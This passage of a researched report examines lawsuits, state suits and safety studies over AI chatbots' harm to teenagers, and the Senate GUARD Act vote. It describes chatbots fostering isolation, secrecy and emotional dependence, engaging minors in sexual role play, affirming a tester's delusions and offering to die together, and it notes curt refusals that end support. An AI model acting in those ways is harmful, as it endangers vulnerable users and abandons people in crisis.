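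The company also argued that J.F. could not cancel the contract while still wanting its benefits. It quoted the complaint's statement that he would use Character.AI again "the first chance he gets", which his lawyers had offered as a sign of addiction. By this reasoning, a child who became more dependent on the app would find it harder to cancel the contract.

Other courts have often accepted the first argument. *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration* (Maatman) describes a December 2025 ruling that an arbitrator must decide whether a minor has validly cancelled a contract as a whole. In *Recent Decision Provides Roadmap to Compel Arbitration of Claims Asserted by Minors*, the law firm Vedder recommends a February 2026 decision involving the gaming company Roblox as a guide for businesses that want to bind young users. But a ruling from Furniss's Texas district,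 discussed in *Arbitration in the Fifth* (Volker, 2025), shows how hard it can be to enforce tick-box terms when a minor downloads an app. Whether a company can hold a teenager to an arbitration clause therefore depends partly on the court and on how the family frames its challenge.

Furniss testified that Character.AI "forced" her family into arbitration, though the families did agree to go. They argued that the clause could not bind children, but said the defendants' "heads I win, tails you lose" strategy left them no practical choice, according to MLex's *Character.AI arbitration clause not enforceable against children, parents argue* (2025). Contesting arbitration could have delayed the case, because a company can appeal immediately if a judge refuses to order it, and the case normally has to stop until the appeal ends. Furniss said Character.AI had made clear that it would keep the family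 in appeals for years.

One of the two families then won a partial award from the arbitrator and told the court about it, as Mealey's *Family Cites Arbitration Win In Bid To Lift Stay* (2025) reported on 1 October. Later that month, a magistrate judge let that child's case resume because the arbitrator had found that the claims fell outside the arbitration clause (Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025)). That finding is narrower than a ruling that a minor cannot be bound by such a clause.

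The alleged $100 cap would limit what the company paid wherever the case was decided. Furniss's statement cites the company's motion as support, but the motion is about who should hear the dispute and contains no argument based on the cap. ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Terms of Service*, an outside analysis, describes a $100 cap in the company's terms, although J.F. accepted the 2023 version. If he could cancel the contract, the cap would no longer apply. Even if he could not, California law, which governs the terms, does not let a company use a contract to excuse its own fraud or deliberate injury. The case settled without a public ruling on the cap.

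Furniss also told senators that the company had made her son give a deposition against his care team's advice while he was in a mental health institution. Defendants can normally question someone who claims psychological injury, though a judge can restrict when and how they do it.

### Juliana Peralta and the other Character.AI suits

Three more families sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google around the day of the Senate hearing. Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), the Seattle firm that also represented Garcia and Furniss, announced the suits on Tuesday 16 September. The families filed on Monday and Tuesday, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025), but Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* lists all three filings on Monday.

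Juliana Peralta, of Thornton, Colorado, died by suicide on 8 November 2023, at 13. She died more than three months before Sewell Setzer, but her parents sued almost a year after his mother did. They allege that chatbot characters drew her into sexual conversations and encouraged her to rely on them as she pulled away from friends and family. According to The Star's *AI chatbots sexually abused children in the US* (2025), one wrote that it could see the two of them "being more than just friends". She told a chatbot several times that she planned to take her life, and her parents say it offered no help or resources.

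Juliana repeatedly wrote "I will shift" in her journal, and Sewell had written the same words in his. The lawyers take this as a sign that both children believed they could join their characters in another reality. "Reality shifting" was already popular among teenagers online, who repeated such lines in the hope of entering a fictional world, and both children could have learned the phrase there. Chatbots that stayed in character might still have made the idea more convincing.

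The second suit concerns a 15-year-old from Saratoga County, New York, whom the lawyers call Nina. Her mother thought the app was for creative writing, but blocked it in December 2024 after reading about Sewell's death. Nina then attempted suicide. She survived, and her lawyers say she has since recovered and stopped using Character.AI. In a note, she had written that "those ai bots made me feel loved". The note and the timing are strong evidence that she was deeply attached to the chatbots, but it is less clear whether the content of the chats had harmed her or whether suddenly losing the app put her in danger. Her lawyers would say that the product created both risks.

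In the third case, the parents of T.S., a 13-year-old from Larimer County, Colorado, allege that obscene conversations on Character.AI left her isolated and confused. She needed a smartphone for medical apps. Her parents had blocked internet and app access with Google's parental controls and vetted every app she asked for, but in August 2025 they found that she had been using Character.AI anyway.

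These suits added a claim against Google that does not depend on who built the underlying model. The families say that Google's app store misled parents by rating Character.AI suitable for children as young as 13. CBS News reported that by the time they sued, the app was rated "Teen" on Google Play and 17+ in Apple's store. This claim would have been easier to prove than Google's role in designing the chatbots, because Google displayed the rating publicly. The families would still have had to show that the rating influenced them, which would have been hard for T.S.'s parents, who did not know she had the app.

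The families settled all of these cases in January 2026, along with Garcia's. Almost a week later, Character.AI and Social Media Victims Law Center issued a joint statement promising to keep working together on youth safety, ABC 17 News reported. The settlements still needed judges' approval, according to the Associated Press. Courts usually review settlements with children because a child cannot safely sign away a legal claim alone. MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026) reported that the parties in Colorado had signed their agreements by 31 July but were still waiting for approval of a minor's settlement.

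Character Technologies has since declared bankruptcy, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026). A bankruptcy filing generally pauses private lawsuits against a company, and anyone it still owes has to seek payment alongside its other creditors. It is not publicly known whether the company had paid the families by then. Google was also a party to the settlements, and the bankruptcy would not normally release it from its own obligations.

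### Later suits against OpenAI and Google

The Raines' suit was the first of many against OpenAI. Another group of lawsuits followed in November 2025. Bernard and Hendrix report that by October 2026, Tech Justice Law (formerly the Tech Justice Law Project) and its partner firms had filed a dozen complaints against the company in California state courts. On 14 October they filed four more, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, who was 15.

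According to Tech Justice Law (2026), Mathias was at the top of his class, liked hiking and making films, and had no history of mental health problems. His family alleges that over three months ChatGPT steered him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that persuaded him that living meant suffering and that dying would free him. Police investigated his death and found nothing in his family life or emotional state to explain it. His father, Charbel Habib, expects AI to help cure cancer and raise productivity, but asked what purpose a chatbot serves by talking to children.

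The claims include wrongful death, product liability and deliberately encouraging suicide. The Habibs have one advantage over the Raines. OpenAI argues that Adam Raine was at risk for years before he used ChatGPT, but on the Habibs' account it could not say that about Mathias. However, the police finding rules out only causes that investigators looked for and could detect, and teenagers often hide distress. The lawyers' summary also doesn't describe the kind of practical help that ChatGPT allegedly gave Adam. If the case depends on a chatbot persuading a boy of a bleak philosophy, OpenAI can argue that the harm came from ideas, which courts are reluctant to treat as a defective product. The full conversations will matter a great deal, especially if they show who raised the subject of death.

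Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who sued on the same day as the Habibs, are adults who survived and are suing for themselves. They say that months of conversation with ChatGPT drove them into psychosis. Hill had wanted to communicate with a dead loved one, and Works had wanted a reliable source of information. Adults can make the same arguments as teenagers' families about GPT-4o's agreeable design, but they cannot blame missing age checks or the lack of parental consent, and they cannot cancel OpenAI's terms by arguing that they were too young to accept them.

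Google now also faces a lawsuit over its own general-purpose chatbot, Gemini. The family's suit, reported in early November 2026, alleges that Gemini helped a 13-year-old girl plan to take her life, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026). Earlier suits accused Google of helping another company and misrating that company's app.

### The cases involving minors

The table lists the suits described in detail above and in the two previous sections. It is not a complete list of claims involving minors. Ages are given at death or, for children who survived, at the time their families sued.

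| Minor | Product | Alleged harm | Court | Filed | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer III, 14 | Character.AI | Death by suicide | Federal, Florida | 22 October 2024 | Settled and dismissed, January 2026 |
| J.F., 17 | Character.AI | Self-harm, violence towards parents, sexual content | Federal, Texas | 9 December 2024 | Settlement announced January 2026 |
| B.R., 11 | Character.AI | Sexual content | Federal, Texas (same suit as J.F.) | 9 December 2024 | Settlement announced January 2026 |
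| Adam Raine, 16 | ChatGPT | Death by suicide | State, San Francisco | 26 August 2025 | Pending in the coordinated proceeding |
| Juliana Peralta, 13 | Character.AI | Death by suicide, sexual content | Federal, Colorado | 15 or 16 September 2025 | Settlement signed by July 2026 |
| T.S., 13 | Character.AI | Sexual content, isolation | Federal, Colorado | 15 or 16 September 2025 | Settlement signed by July 2026; a minor's settlement then needed approval |
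| "Nina", 15 | Character.AI | Suicide attempt, sexual content | Federal, New York | 15 or 16 September 2025 | Settlement announced January 2026 |
| Mathias Habib, 15 | ChatGPT | Death by suicide | State, San Francisco | 14 October 2026 | Pending; lawyers expect it to join the coordinated proceeding |

None of the eight has produced a finding on whether a chatbot caused the harm.

### Suits by states

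State attorneys general can sue without representing any particular family. Kentucky's was the first to sue over harm from chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Attorney General Russell Coleman sued Character Technologies on 8 January 2026, a day after the company told courts it was settling with the families. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI* reports that he sued under Kentucky's consumer data protection act and other state laws, alleging that the app lacked meaningful age verification and effective filters.

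A less redacted version of Kentucky's complaint became public in October. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* that the complaint describes conversations from 2025, some allegedly with children, in which characters encouraged users to starve or hurt themselves. One called a user a "whale". If the dates are right, the app was still producing such messages after Garcia and Furniss had sued and the company had promised better safeguards. Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour. Later safety measures may have worked, but a few test conversations would easily miss an occasional failure.

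Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, eight more states did so, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. As examples of harm, the states cite ChatGPT encouraging suicide or failing to discourage it, giving dangerous medical advice and feeding delusions. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent, and they object to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. In the Senate, Furniss made much the same complaint about Character.AI's rating.

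States suing under consumer law have an easier case to prove than the parents do. A parent in a wrongful-death suit has to connect a company's conduct to one child's death, and the defendant can argue that other things in the child's life caused it. A state accusing a company of deception mainly has to show that the company made a misleading claim that would matter to ordinary consumers. It usually doesn't have to prove that any particular person relied on the claim or that ChatGPT caused a death. If the state wins, a court can order the company to change its conduct and pay penalties.

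The free-speech defence is also weaker in these cases, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. The states are challenging what OpenAI said about ChatGPT, so they can win without a ruling on whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. OpenAI can still argue that phrases such as "trustworthy and reliable" are too vague to be false, or that it disclosed the risks. Its specific claims about age ratings and protections for children are harder to defend as general praise.

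A victory for the states would therefore do little to establish causation. A court could accept or reject the claim that OpenAI exaggerated ChatGPT's safety without deciding whether the product contributed to Adam Raine's death. The suits could still help families indirectly if they make internal safety records public.

### What recurs across the complaints

According to the complaints, most of the children withdrew from family or friends, sometimes with the chatbot's encouragement. Characters told J.F. that his parents did not care about him, and ChatGPT told Adam Raine that it had seen a side of him his brother had not. The chats also often involved secrecy. A character asked Juliana to share "a cute little secret" and promised not to tell, the character Shonie confided in J.F. about self-harm, and ChatGPT asked Adam not to leave a sign that his family might find.

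All the Character.AI suits include allegations of sexual content, but the main allegations about Adam and Mathias do not. The difference more likely reflects the products than a standard template for complaints, since the same lawyers worked on cases against both Character.AI and OpenAI. Character.AI offered romantic characters and role play, while ChatGPT mainly acted as an assistant.

The most consistent complaint is that chatbots responded weakly to a crisis, but the details vary. Juliana's parents say she got no help. J.F. got one suggestion to call a hotline among many harmful replies, and ChatGPT referred Adam to help dozens of times while continuing the conversation. Adding a hotline number would address the problem in Juliana's case but not in Adam's.

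This repetition is weaker evidence than it would be if the families had come forward independently. Social Media Victims Law Center worked on every case in the table except the Raines', and Tech Justice Law helped with theirs. Lawyers choose which families to represent, and they have good reason to pick cases that resemble one that has already survived a motion to dismiss. They then search thousands of messages for passages that fit their legal claims. Someone looking for evidence of isolation in a lonely teenager's chats will probably find some, and conversations where the chatbot encouraged the child to see friends are less likely to appear in the complaint. The problem is even clearer in the eight October state suits, which share counsel and contain long identical passages. As evidence of what ChatGPT does, they should count as closer to one source than eight.

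Publicity also shaped how later families understood what had happened. Nina's mother, for example, blocked the app after reading about Sewell. Parents who know those stories may notice warning signs they would otherwise have missed, but they may also be quicker to blame a chatbot for a decline that had several causes.

None of this could have influenced the earliest chats. Juliana died in November 2023, the month Furniss found the messages on her son's phone, and Sewell died the following February. The first lawsuit came eight months after that. The lawyers chose which exchanges to quote, but they did not create them, and three children in different states had received disturbing messages from Character.AI before any of these families sued. That is good evidence that the product could fail in similar ways with different users, but it doesn't show how often it did. To measure that, researchers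 would need a random sample of teenagers' conversations, and only the companies have the records to draw one from.

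## Product tests, surveys and studies of suicide risk

Megan Garcia told senators that what happened to her son was "not a rare or isolated case". Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, who testified after the parents, called the families' stories "just the tip of the iceberg", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. Both made claims about frequency, which a parent cannot judge from one family's experience. Product tests can show whether chatbots also write dangerous replies to other people, and surveys can show how many teenagers use them. It is much harder to determine whether chatbots cause more suicides, and no study has done so yet.

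### The Meta AI tests

Torney's main evidence was a test of Meta AI, the chatbot built into Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook. Common Sense Media ran the test with the Brainstorm Lab, a mental health group at Stanford Medicine. The testers used accounts with a stated age of 14 and wrote to the chatbot about self-harm, eating disorders, drugs and sex, as a troubled teenager might. Common Sense Media (2025) released the results on 28 August 2025, less than three weeks before the hearing.

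*Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025) reports that even when the testers clearly mentioned suicide or self-harm, only about one in five conversations led to an appropriate crisis response. In one conversation about suicide, Meta AI asked, "Do you want to do it together?" It also returned to suicide plans unprompted in later conversations. Common Sense Media's *Meta AI* reports that the chatbot's memory of one tester kept her weight-loss goals but left out that she loved her sister and liked history class.

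The one-in-five figure depends on what the testers counted as appropriate. When a tester announced an immediate plan to die, Meta AI replied, "Whoa. You gotta talk to someone." Torney presented this as a failure because the reply included no crisis resources. That standard is reasonable, but it counts both a missing hotline number and an offer to die together as failures.

Neither Torney's statement nor the published assessment gives the number of conversations. If the testers held ten conversations and two went well, the true rate of good responses could plausibly be from 3% to 56%. With 20 good responses out of 100, the range would narrow to between 13% and 29%. Both ranges hold only if the conversations were a fair sample of what a suicidal teenager would write, which is unknown.

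Common Sense Media also launched a petition against Meta's AI companions when it released the results, and it gave Meta only two business days' notice. Torney said *The Washington Post* had reviewed the tests and independently corroborated many of them. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, includes the *Post*'s article, whose headline says Instagram's chatbot "helped teen accounts plan suicide".

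None of the three families at the hearing had sued Meta, so these tests could not confirm what Character.AI or ChatGPT wrote to their sons. Torney's statement does include some evidence about those products. A Character.AI chatbot claimed to be real, and a tester pretending to have symptoms of psychosis told ChatGPT, running GPT-5, that a "Council of Gods" advised her day and night. ChatGPT called her connection to the gods sacred and offered to be "a safe space" for her. The reply resembles the ones Adam Raine received, although it came from a newer model and was prompted by a tester, not a family with a lawsuit.

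Torney's caption goes too far in saying that ChatGPT encouraged the tester to distrust her family. ChatGPT failed to recognize a psychiatric emergency, but when the tester wrote that her mother wanted to take the gods away, it answered that her mother might not understand and asked whether the two had talked about it.

Like the test accounts in Garcia's complaint, these tests show that a product can give a dangerous reply, but not how often an ordinary teenager would see one, because testers can keep pushing until they get one. Short tests can also miss problems. Adam exchanged hundreds of messages with ChatGPT on some days, and testers are unlikely to keep that up for months.

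### Tests by other researchers

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, another campaign group, tested ChatGPT in 2025 by posing as a 13-year-old who was struggling with self-harm. PBS reported the results in *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. According to the review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, 44% of the replies were harmful, and some of these included a plan for suicide.

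Academic researchers have found similar problems in companion and therapy chatbots. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, a small pilot study, researchers posed as troubled teenagers and proposed six bad ideas, including dropping out of school and dating an older teacher, to each of ten chatbots. The chatbots endorsed almost a third of the proposals. The two AI companions supported seven of the 12 they received, compared with 12 of 48 for the eight therapy chatbots.

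All ten chatbots responded immediately to explicit talk of suicide or violence. But when a girl with depression said she wanted to join her AI friends "in eternity", three of the ten, including both companions, did not recognize the reference to death and responded supportively. One companion described eternity as a place where they could be together, free from pain. This supports Garcia's reading of her son's last messages about coming home, because it shows that a companion can treat a veiled reference to death as part of a love story. It does not show that this happened to Sewell, and two companions are too few to represent the whole market.

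A larger study, *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, examined 25 chatbots and 75 conversations. All ten general-purpose chatbots had a written policy on self-harm content, but only seven of the 15 companion chatbots did. Nine companions set a minimum age of 18, while only five had any age verification. A written policy gives a company's staff and software more to enforce, but it does not guarantee a safe reply. OpenAI had rules on self-harm throughout the months when Adam was using ChatGPT.

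### Whether newer models do better

Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (November 2025) reported on tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, again with Stanford psychiatrists. All four responded significantly better than before when a teenager spoke openly about suicide. They usually took such statements seriously, gave a crisis line and encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult.

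The chatbots did much worse when the warning signs emerged gradually over a long conversation. The testers called these signs "missed breadcrumbs". In one exchange, Meta AI correctly raised the possibility of an eating disorder but dropped the subject as soon as the tester blamed an upset stomach. Claude was better at connecting scattered signs and harder to steer off the subject. When a tester described a series of impulsive decisions, it expressed growing concern and repeatedly urged her to talk to someone. Common Sense Media still rated all four chatbots unsafe for teenagers seeking emotional support.

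Education Week (2025) reported that two of the companies objected that the tests did not account for their safeguards. Meta said the tests predated important updates. That objection is partly fair because companies change these products often, but Torney had told senators in September that his team was still getting dangerous replies from Meta AI the night before the hearing.

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, November 2026), the largest test so far, ran 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbots. Twelve clinicians helped design the test and wrote 106 starting scenarios, which the researchers turned into 983 versions. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the teenager and adapted its messages to each reply. Another model then judged the chatbot against up to 22 safety criteria, such as whether it recognized a risk, suggested suitable help or encouraged emotional dependence.

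Only some conversations began with a prompt that gave the user's age and told the chatbot to focus on safety and reduce emotional dependence. The table shows how often the chatbots failed.

| Type of failure | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria combined | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Missing or mishandling indirect suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
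| Mishandling self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |

The prompt greatly reduced emotional dependence but did not improve responses to indirect signs of suicide risk. An instruction can tell a model to be less intimate, but it probably cannot make the model detect a hint it would otherwise miss. Without the prompt, failures on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when the simulated teenager pushed back against a limit. When the teenager declined outside help, more than 90% of the chatbots became more likely to encourage dependence.

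Mock and colleagues counted failures on individual criteria, including late or incomplete help, in scenarios meant to be difficult, so these percentages do not mean that chatbots endanger teenagers in 43% of conversations. They also tested the models through APIs, the connections that outside developers use, which may have left out protections that companies add to their own apps. Four clinicians rated how realistic the simulated teenagers sounded, but only for a small sample. Even with these limits, the results are strong evidence that the weakness with indirect warnings has persisted through several generations of models.

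Common Sense Media has since tested other kinds of product. In May 2026, after more than 3,100 exchanges with five AI therapy apps, it rated one of the most popular an "unacceptable" risk and said it had identified a safer design (*Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens*, 2026). That July, it found that the AI features in Google Search repeatedly missed signs of children in crisis, according to CSBA's *New risk assessment of AI features included in Google Search*. Teenagers can therefore encounter the problem without choosing to open a chatbot.

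### How many teenagers use chatbots

At the hearing, Torney said that three in four teenagers were "already using AI companions". In his written statement, he said more carefully that 72% "have used" them and that over half use them regularly. The 72% includes anyone who tried one and lost interest. Torney also counts general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT as companions when people use them for emotional support or mental health, so by his definition Adam had an AI companion.

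Torney also said that only 37% of parents know their children use AI. Senator Katie Britt combined the two figures, saying that three in four children were using "this" but only 37% of parents were aware. The figures come from different surveys, and the 37% is from a 2024 report on generative AI in general, so it doesn't show how many parents know their child uses an AI companion. That share could well be lower, since a parent may know only that a child uses ChatGPT for homework, as the Raines did.

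Fewer young people use chatbots for the kind of conversation at issue in the lawsuits. According to a 2026 study that Mock and colleagues cite, nearly one in five American teenagers and young adults use AI for mental health advice, which would still be millions of people.

A November 2026 study by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 online in 16 countries. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reported that 33% had used AI as a companion, 68% had asked it for advice and 82% had used it to look something up. In the United States, Britain and Canada, nearly half had used AI no more than a few times in the past month. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most young people who use AI companions have friends.

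Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports a similar figure from a survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organization. More than a third had an AI companion, and most of them found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. Neither this figure nor Gallup's is directly comparable with the American 72%, because both surveys include young adults and other countries. Gallup also left out 13- and 14-year-olds, the ages at which Juliana Peralta and Sewell Setzer died.

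A survey of 3,466 American adolescents comes closest to testing the parents' claim. According to the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Younger adolescents reported both more often. Even if the true rates were a tenth of these, they would not represent isolated cases.

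However, the survey relies on what teenagers remember and how they understood the questions. One teenager might report encouragement after a chatbot urged self-harm, and another after it merely agreed that life felt hopeless. Almost half of respondents reported at least one harm, although only about 60% had used a conversational chatbot, which suggests that the survey defined harm broadly. Researchers could check what respondents meant by asking a sample of them to share the conversations.

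### Loneliness and the direction of cause

People in the Gallup study who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. The researchers warned that this finding could not show whether loneliness led them to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explained both. One boy might start talking to a chatbot because he has no one to sit with at lunch, another might stop seeing friends because he prefers the chatbot, and a third might be lonely and drawn to chatbots because he has moved to a new town. All three would give the same answers in a survey that questions each person once.

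By following the same people over time, researchers can see whether distress or heavy chatbot use came first. The review of generative AI and adolescent mental health describes a large follow-up study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI, partly because people wanted company or escape. This supports the view that distress leads to heavy chatbot use, but it doesn't rule out the reverse, or that each makes the other worse.

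Randomized trials are better at isolating cause, since chance decides who uses the product. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and others, the control group, for one day. Compared with the control group, the two-week group became slightly less lonely, saw more people in person and spent more time socializing. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the two-week group could use AI again.

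The result lends some support to Mitch Prinstein's warning to senators that time with a chatbot replaces time with people. He based it on research showing that the quality of adolescent friendships predicts health, income and mortality 40 years later. But Zhao and colleagues were not studying teenagers in particular, and 84.4% of their participants used AI mostly for productivity. Someone who loses a writing assistant may ask a colleague for help, but the case of Nina, who attempted suicide after her mother blocked Character.AI, suggests that a lonely 14-year-old who loses a companion may have no one else to turn to. Participants also knew they were giving up AI, which may have prompted them to socialize more or to report feeling better.

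"AI companions reduce loneliness", a Harvard Business School working paper, offers some evidence of benefit. Torney cites it as the source of the claim that AI companions can reduce loneliness, which he dismissed as "false and dangerous". His own tests did not measure loneliness, so they cannot contradict the paper. A companion could make many adults feel better for an evening and still respond badly to a suicidal child. The paper's experiments involved adults, so its findings may not apply to children.

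He also called it false and cynical to argue that refusing to discuss mental health could harm teenagers. But in its assessment of Meta AI, his own organization criticized the chatbot for answering requests for support with "Sorry, I can't help". A refusal that directs a teenager to a person is different from one that ends the conversation, but none of the tests measured what teenagers do after either kind. Common Sense Media acknowledged in November 2025 that its tests did not assess long-term outcomes or whether teenagers followed advice to seek help.

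There appears to be no randomized trial of how companions or general-purpose chatbots affect suicidal thoughts or self-harm among minors.

### Why lawsuits cannot measure the risk

Some teenagers who use chatbots would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect on them. There are roughly 21 million Americans aged 13 to 17, and if 72% have used an AI companion in Torney's broad sense, that is about 15 million users. Suppose that 6 in 100,000 die by suicide each year, a round figure roughly in line with recent US death rates for this age group. The expected number of deaths is then:

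15,000,000 × 6 ÷ 100,000 = 900 a year

Many of those 900 would have used a chatbot recently, and some would have told it about their suicidal thoughts, as people in distress often do. Finding such a conversation on a child's phone after a death is therefore not enough to show that the chatbot contributed to the death, and the chatbot's replies are much better evidence.

The next table shows how the total would change if chatbots altered the average user's risk.

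| Effect of chatbots on users' risk | Deaths a year | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Lower it by 10% | 810 | 90 fewer |
| No effect | 900 | None |
| Raise it by 10% | 990 | 90 more |
| Double it | 1,800 | 900 more |

The lawsuits cannot show which row is closest to the truth. Those described in the previous sections involve four teenagers who died, while at this rate about 2,700 users would have died over three years even if chatbots had no effect. The small number of suits does not mean the risk is small, because families can sue only if they find the conversations, connect them to the death and find a lawyer. Juliana's parents took almost two years to file. If chatbots caused 90 extra deaths a year, most might never reach a court. Publicity can also increase the number of suits when the number of deaths has not changed.

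The lawsuits also provide no evidence about lives that chatbots may have saved. A teenager who calls a crisis line at a chatbot's suggestion has no reason to sue, and her parents may never hear about it. To estimate the overall effect, researchers would have to count any deaths that chatbots contributed to and any they prevented.

Comparing the death rates of users and non-users would not solve the problem either. If 1.5 million of the 15 million users confided in chatbots because they were already in distress, and their risk was three times the average, or 18 in 100,000, about 270 of them would die each year. The other 13.5 million users would account for 630 deaths, a rate of less than 5 in 100,000. Confiding in a chatbot would look dangerous, even though chatbots caused none of the deaths in this example.

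None of this disproves the parents' claims about their own sons, because averages describe large groups. Chatbots could do most users no harm, or even lower the overall suicide rate, and still have contributed to a few deaths. Adam's exchange about leaving a sign for his family would be just as troubling if no other user had received a similar reply.

### How researchers could measure the risk

A trial that counted suicides would have to be very large, because suicide is rare. Even if chatbots doubled the risk, researchers would need to follow about 700,000 teenagers for a year, half of them assigned to use chatbots, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a 20% increase would take about 14 million. Assigning children to use a product that might endanger them would also be unethical.

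Companies could instead test safer designs. They could randomly give some teenage users a version that ends role play at the first sign of danger or offers to connect them to a counsellor, while others kept the current version with its existing protections. Suicidal thoughts, self-harm and emergency visits are more common than deaths, so a trial that measured them could be much smaller than one that measured deaths. Independent researchers would need to run it, with consent and a plan for helping anyone in crisis.

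Past product changes, such as Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors, could also serve as natural experiments. Researchers could compare users who were just under 18 with those who had just turned 18, since the two groups should otherwise be very similar. If self-harm fell only in the younger group, that would suggest the chats had been harmful. If it rose for a few weeks before falling, that might mean suddenly losing a companion carries its own risk. But many 17-year-olds may have lied about their age or moved to another app, which would make any effect harder to see.

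The most practical way to study deaths is probably to link chatbot records to health records, as Prinstein proposed in his written answers. Researchers could compare the conversations of teenagers who died or were hospitalized, from the preceding months, with those of others of the same age, sex and psychiatric history. They would need to record how long each teenager talked to the chatbot, whether it detected warning signs and whether it encouraged or discouraged contact with other people. Teenagers who have died cannot give the consent that Prinstein wanted, so their families or an ethics board would have to decide whether researchers could read their conversations.

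## How the testimony reached the committee's 22–0 vote

The Senate Judiciary Committee voted 22–0 without waiting for research of this kind. According to Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, "harrowing testimony" from the families drove the unanimous vote. But the parents had testified seven and a half months before the vote, and Hawley was already investigating chatbots when they spoke.

### From the Meta inquiry to the bill

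Hawley opened an investigation of Meta in August 2025, after the press reported on leaked guidelines that allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic" and "sensual" conversations with children. Katie Britt of Alabama and Brian Schatz of Hawaii joined him in a letter to the company, according to *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Priorities Advanced out of Senate Judiciary Committee* (Office of Senator Katie Britt, 2026).

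On 18 September, two days after the parents testified, Hawley sent document requests to Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, with a deadline of 17 October. He wrote that "recent testimony has expanded the investigation's scope" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). He also accused chatbots of mocking a child's faith, a detail that almost certainly came from Mandi Furniss.

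The letter also contains a weaker claim, that more than 70% of American children "are now using AI chatbots". Hawley probably based it on Common Sense Media's finding that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. He repeated the claim when he announced the bill in October, in a statement quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation.

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October, six weeks after the hearing. Megan Garcia spoke at a news conference that day. Britt, Chris Murphy of Connecticut and Mark Warner of Virginia were the other original sponsors, and seven more senators had signed on by 10 December, according to *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025). When the committee voted, nine of its 22 members were sponsors, including Chris Coons of Delaware, who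 joined that day.

The parents seem to have mattered more than the documents Hawley demanded. In their statements on the April vote, he and Blumenthal both mention the families, but neither mentions anything the companies handed over.

Hawley also worked with Richard Durbin on the AI LEAD Act, which would let victims sue AI companies. The bill answers one of the parents' requests, access to the courts, more directly than the GUARD Act does. But Durbin had promised such a bill at the start of the hearing, before any witness spoke. Social Media Victims Law Center, the firm that represented Garcia and Furniss, endorsed it, as did the head of a trial lawyers' association, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*.

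### The parents' letter

The parents also had a rival bill to worry about in the week of the vote. On Tuesday 28 April, Schatz and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the CHATBOT Act. It would make companies offer family accounts that let parents read a child's chat logs and set time limits. Roll Call reported that these accounts would be mandatory for children under 13 and optional for teenagers. The bill did not require age verification.

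OpenAI supported the GUARD Act, saying it reflected many provisions that the company had "advanced with Common Sense Media" in a proposed California law, according to *Hawley’s AI Chatbot Bill Expected to Pass Committee* (Mitchell, 2026). Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media had testified alongside the parents, so the dispute was not simply between families and the industry.

The Raines, Garcia and Furniss wrote to the senior Republican and Democrat on both the Judiciary and Commerce committees. Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* reports that hundreds of others signed the letter, and The Tech Oversight Project (2026) puts the number of parents at more than 400. The parents contrasted the GUARD Act with proposals that offered only "the bare minimum safeguards Big Tech is willing to support", or that left children and their parents to do most of the work of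 keeping the children safe, but they did not name the Cruz–Schatz bill.

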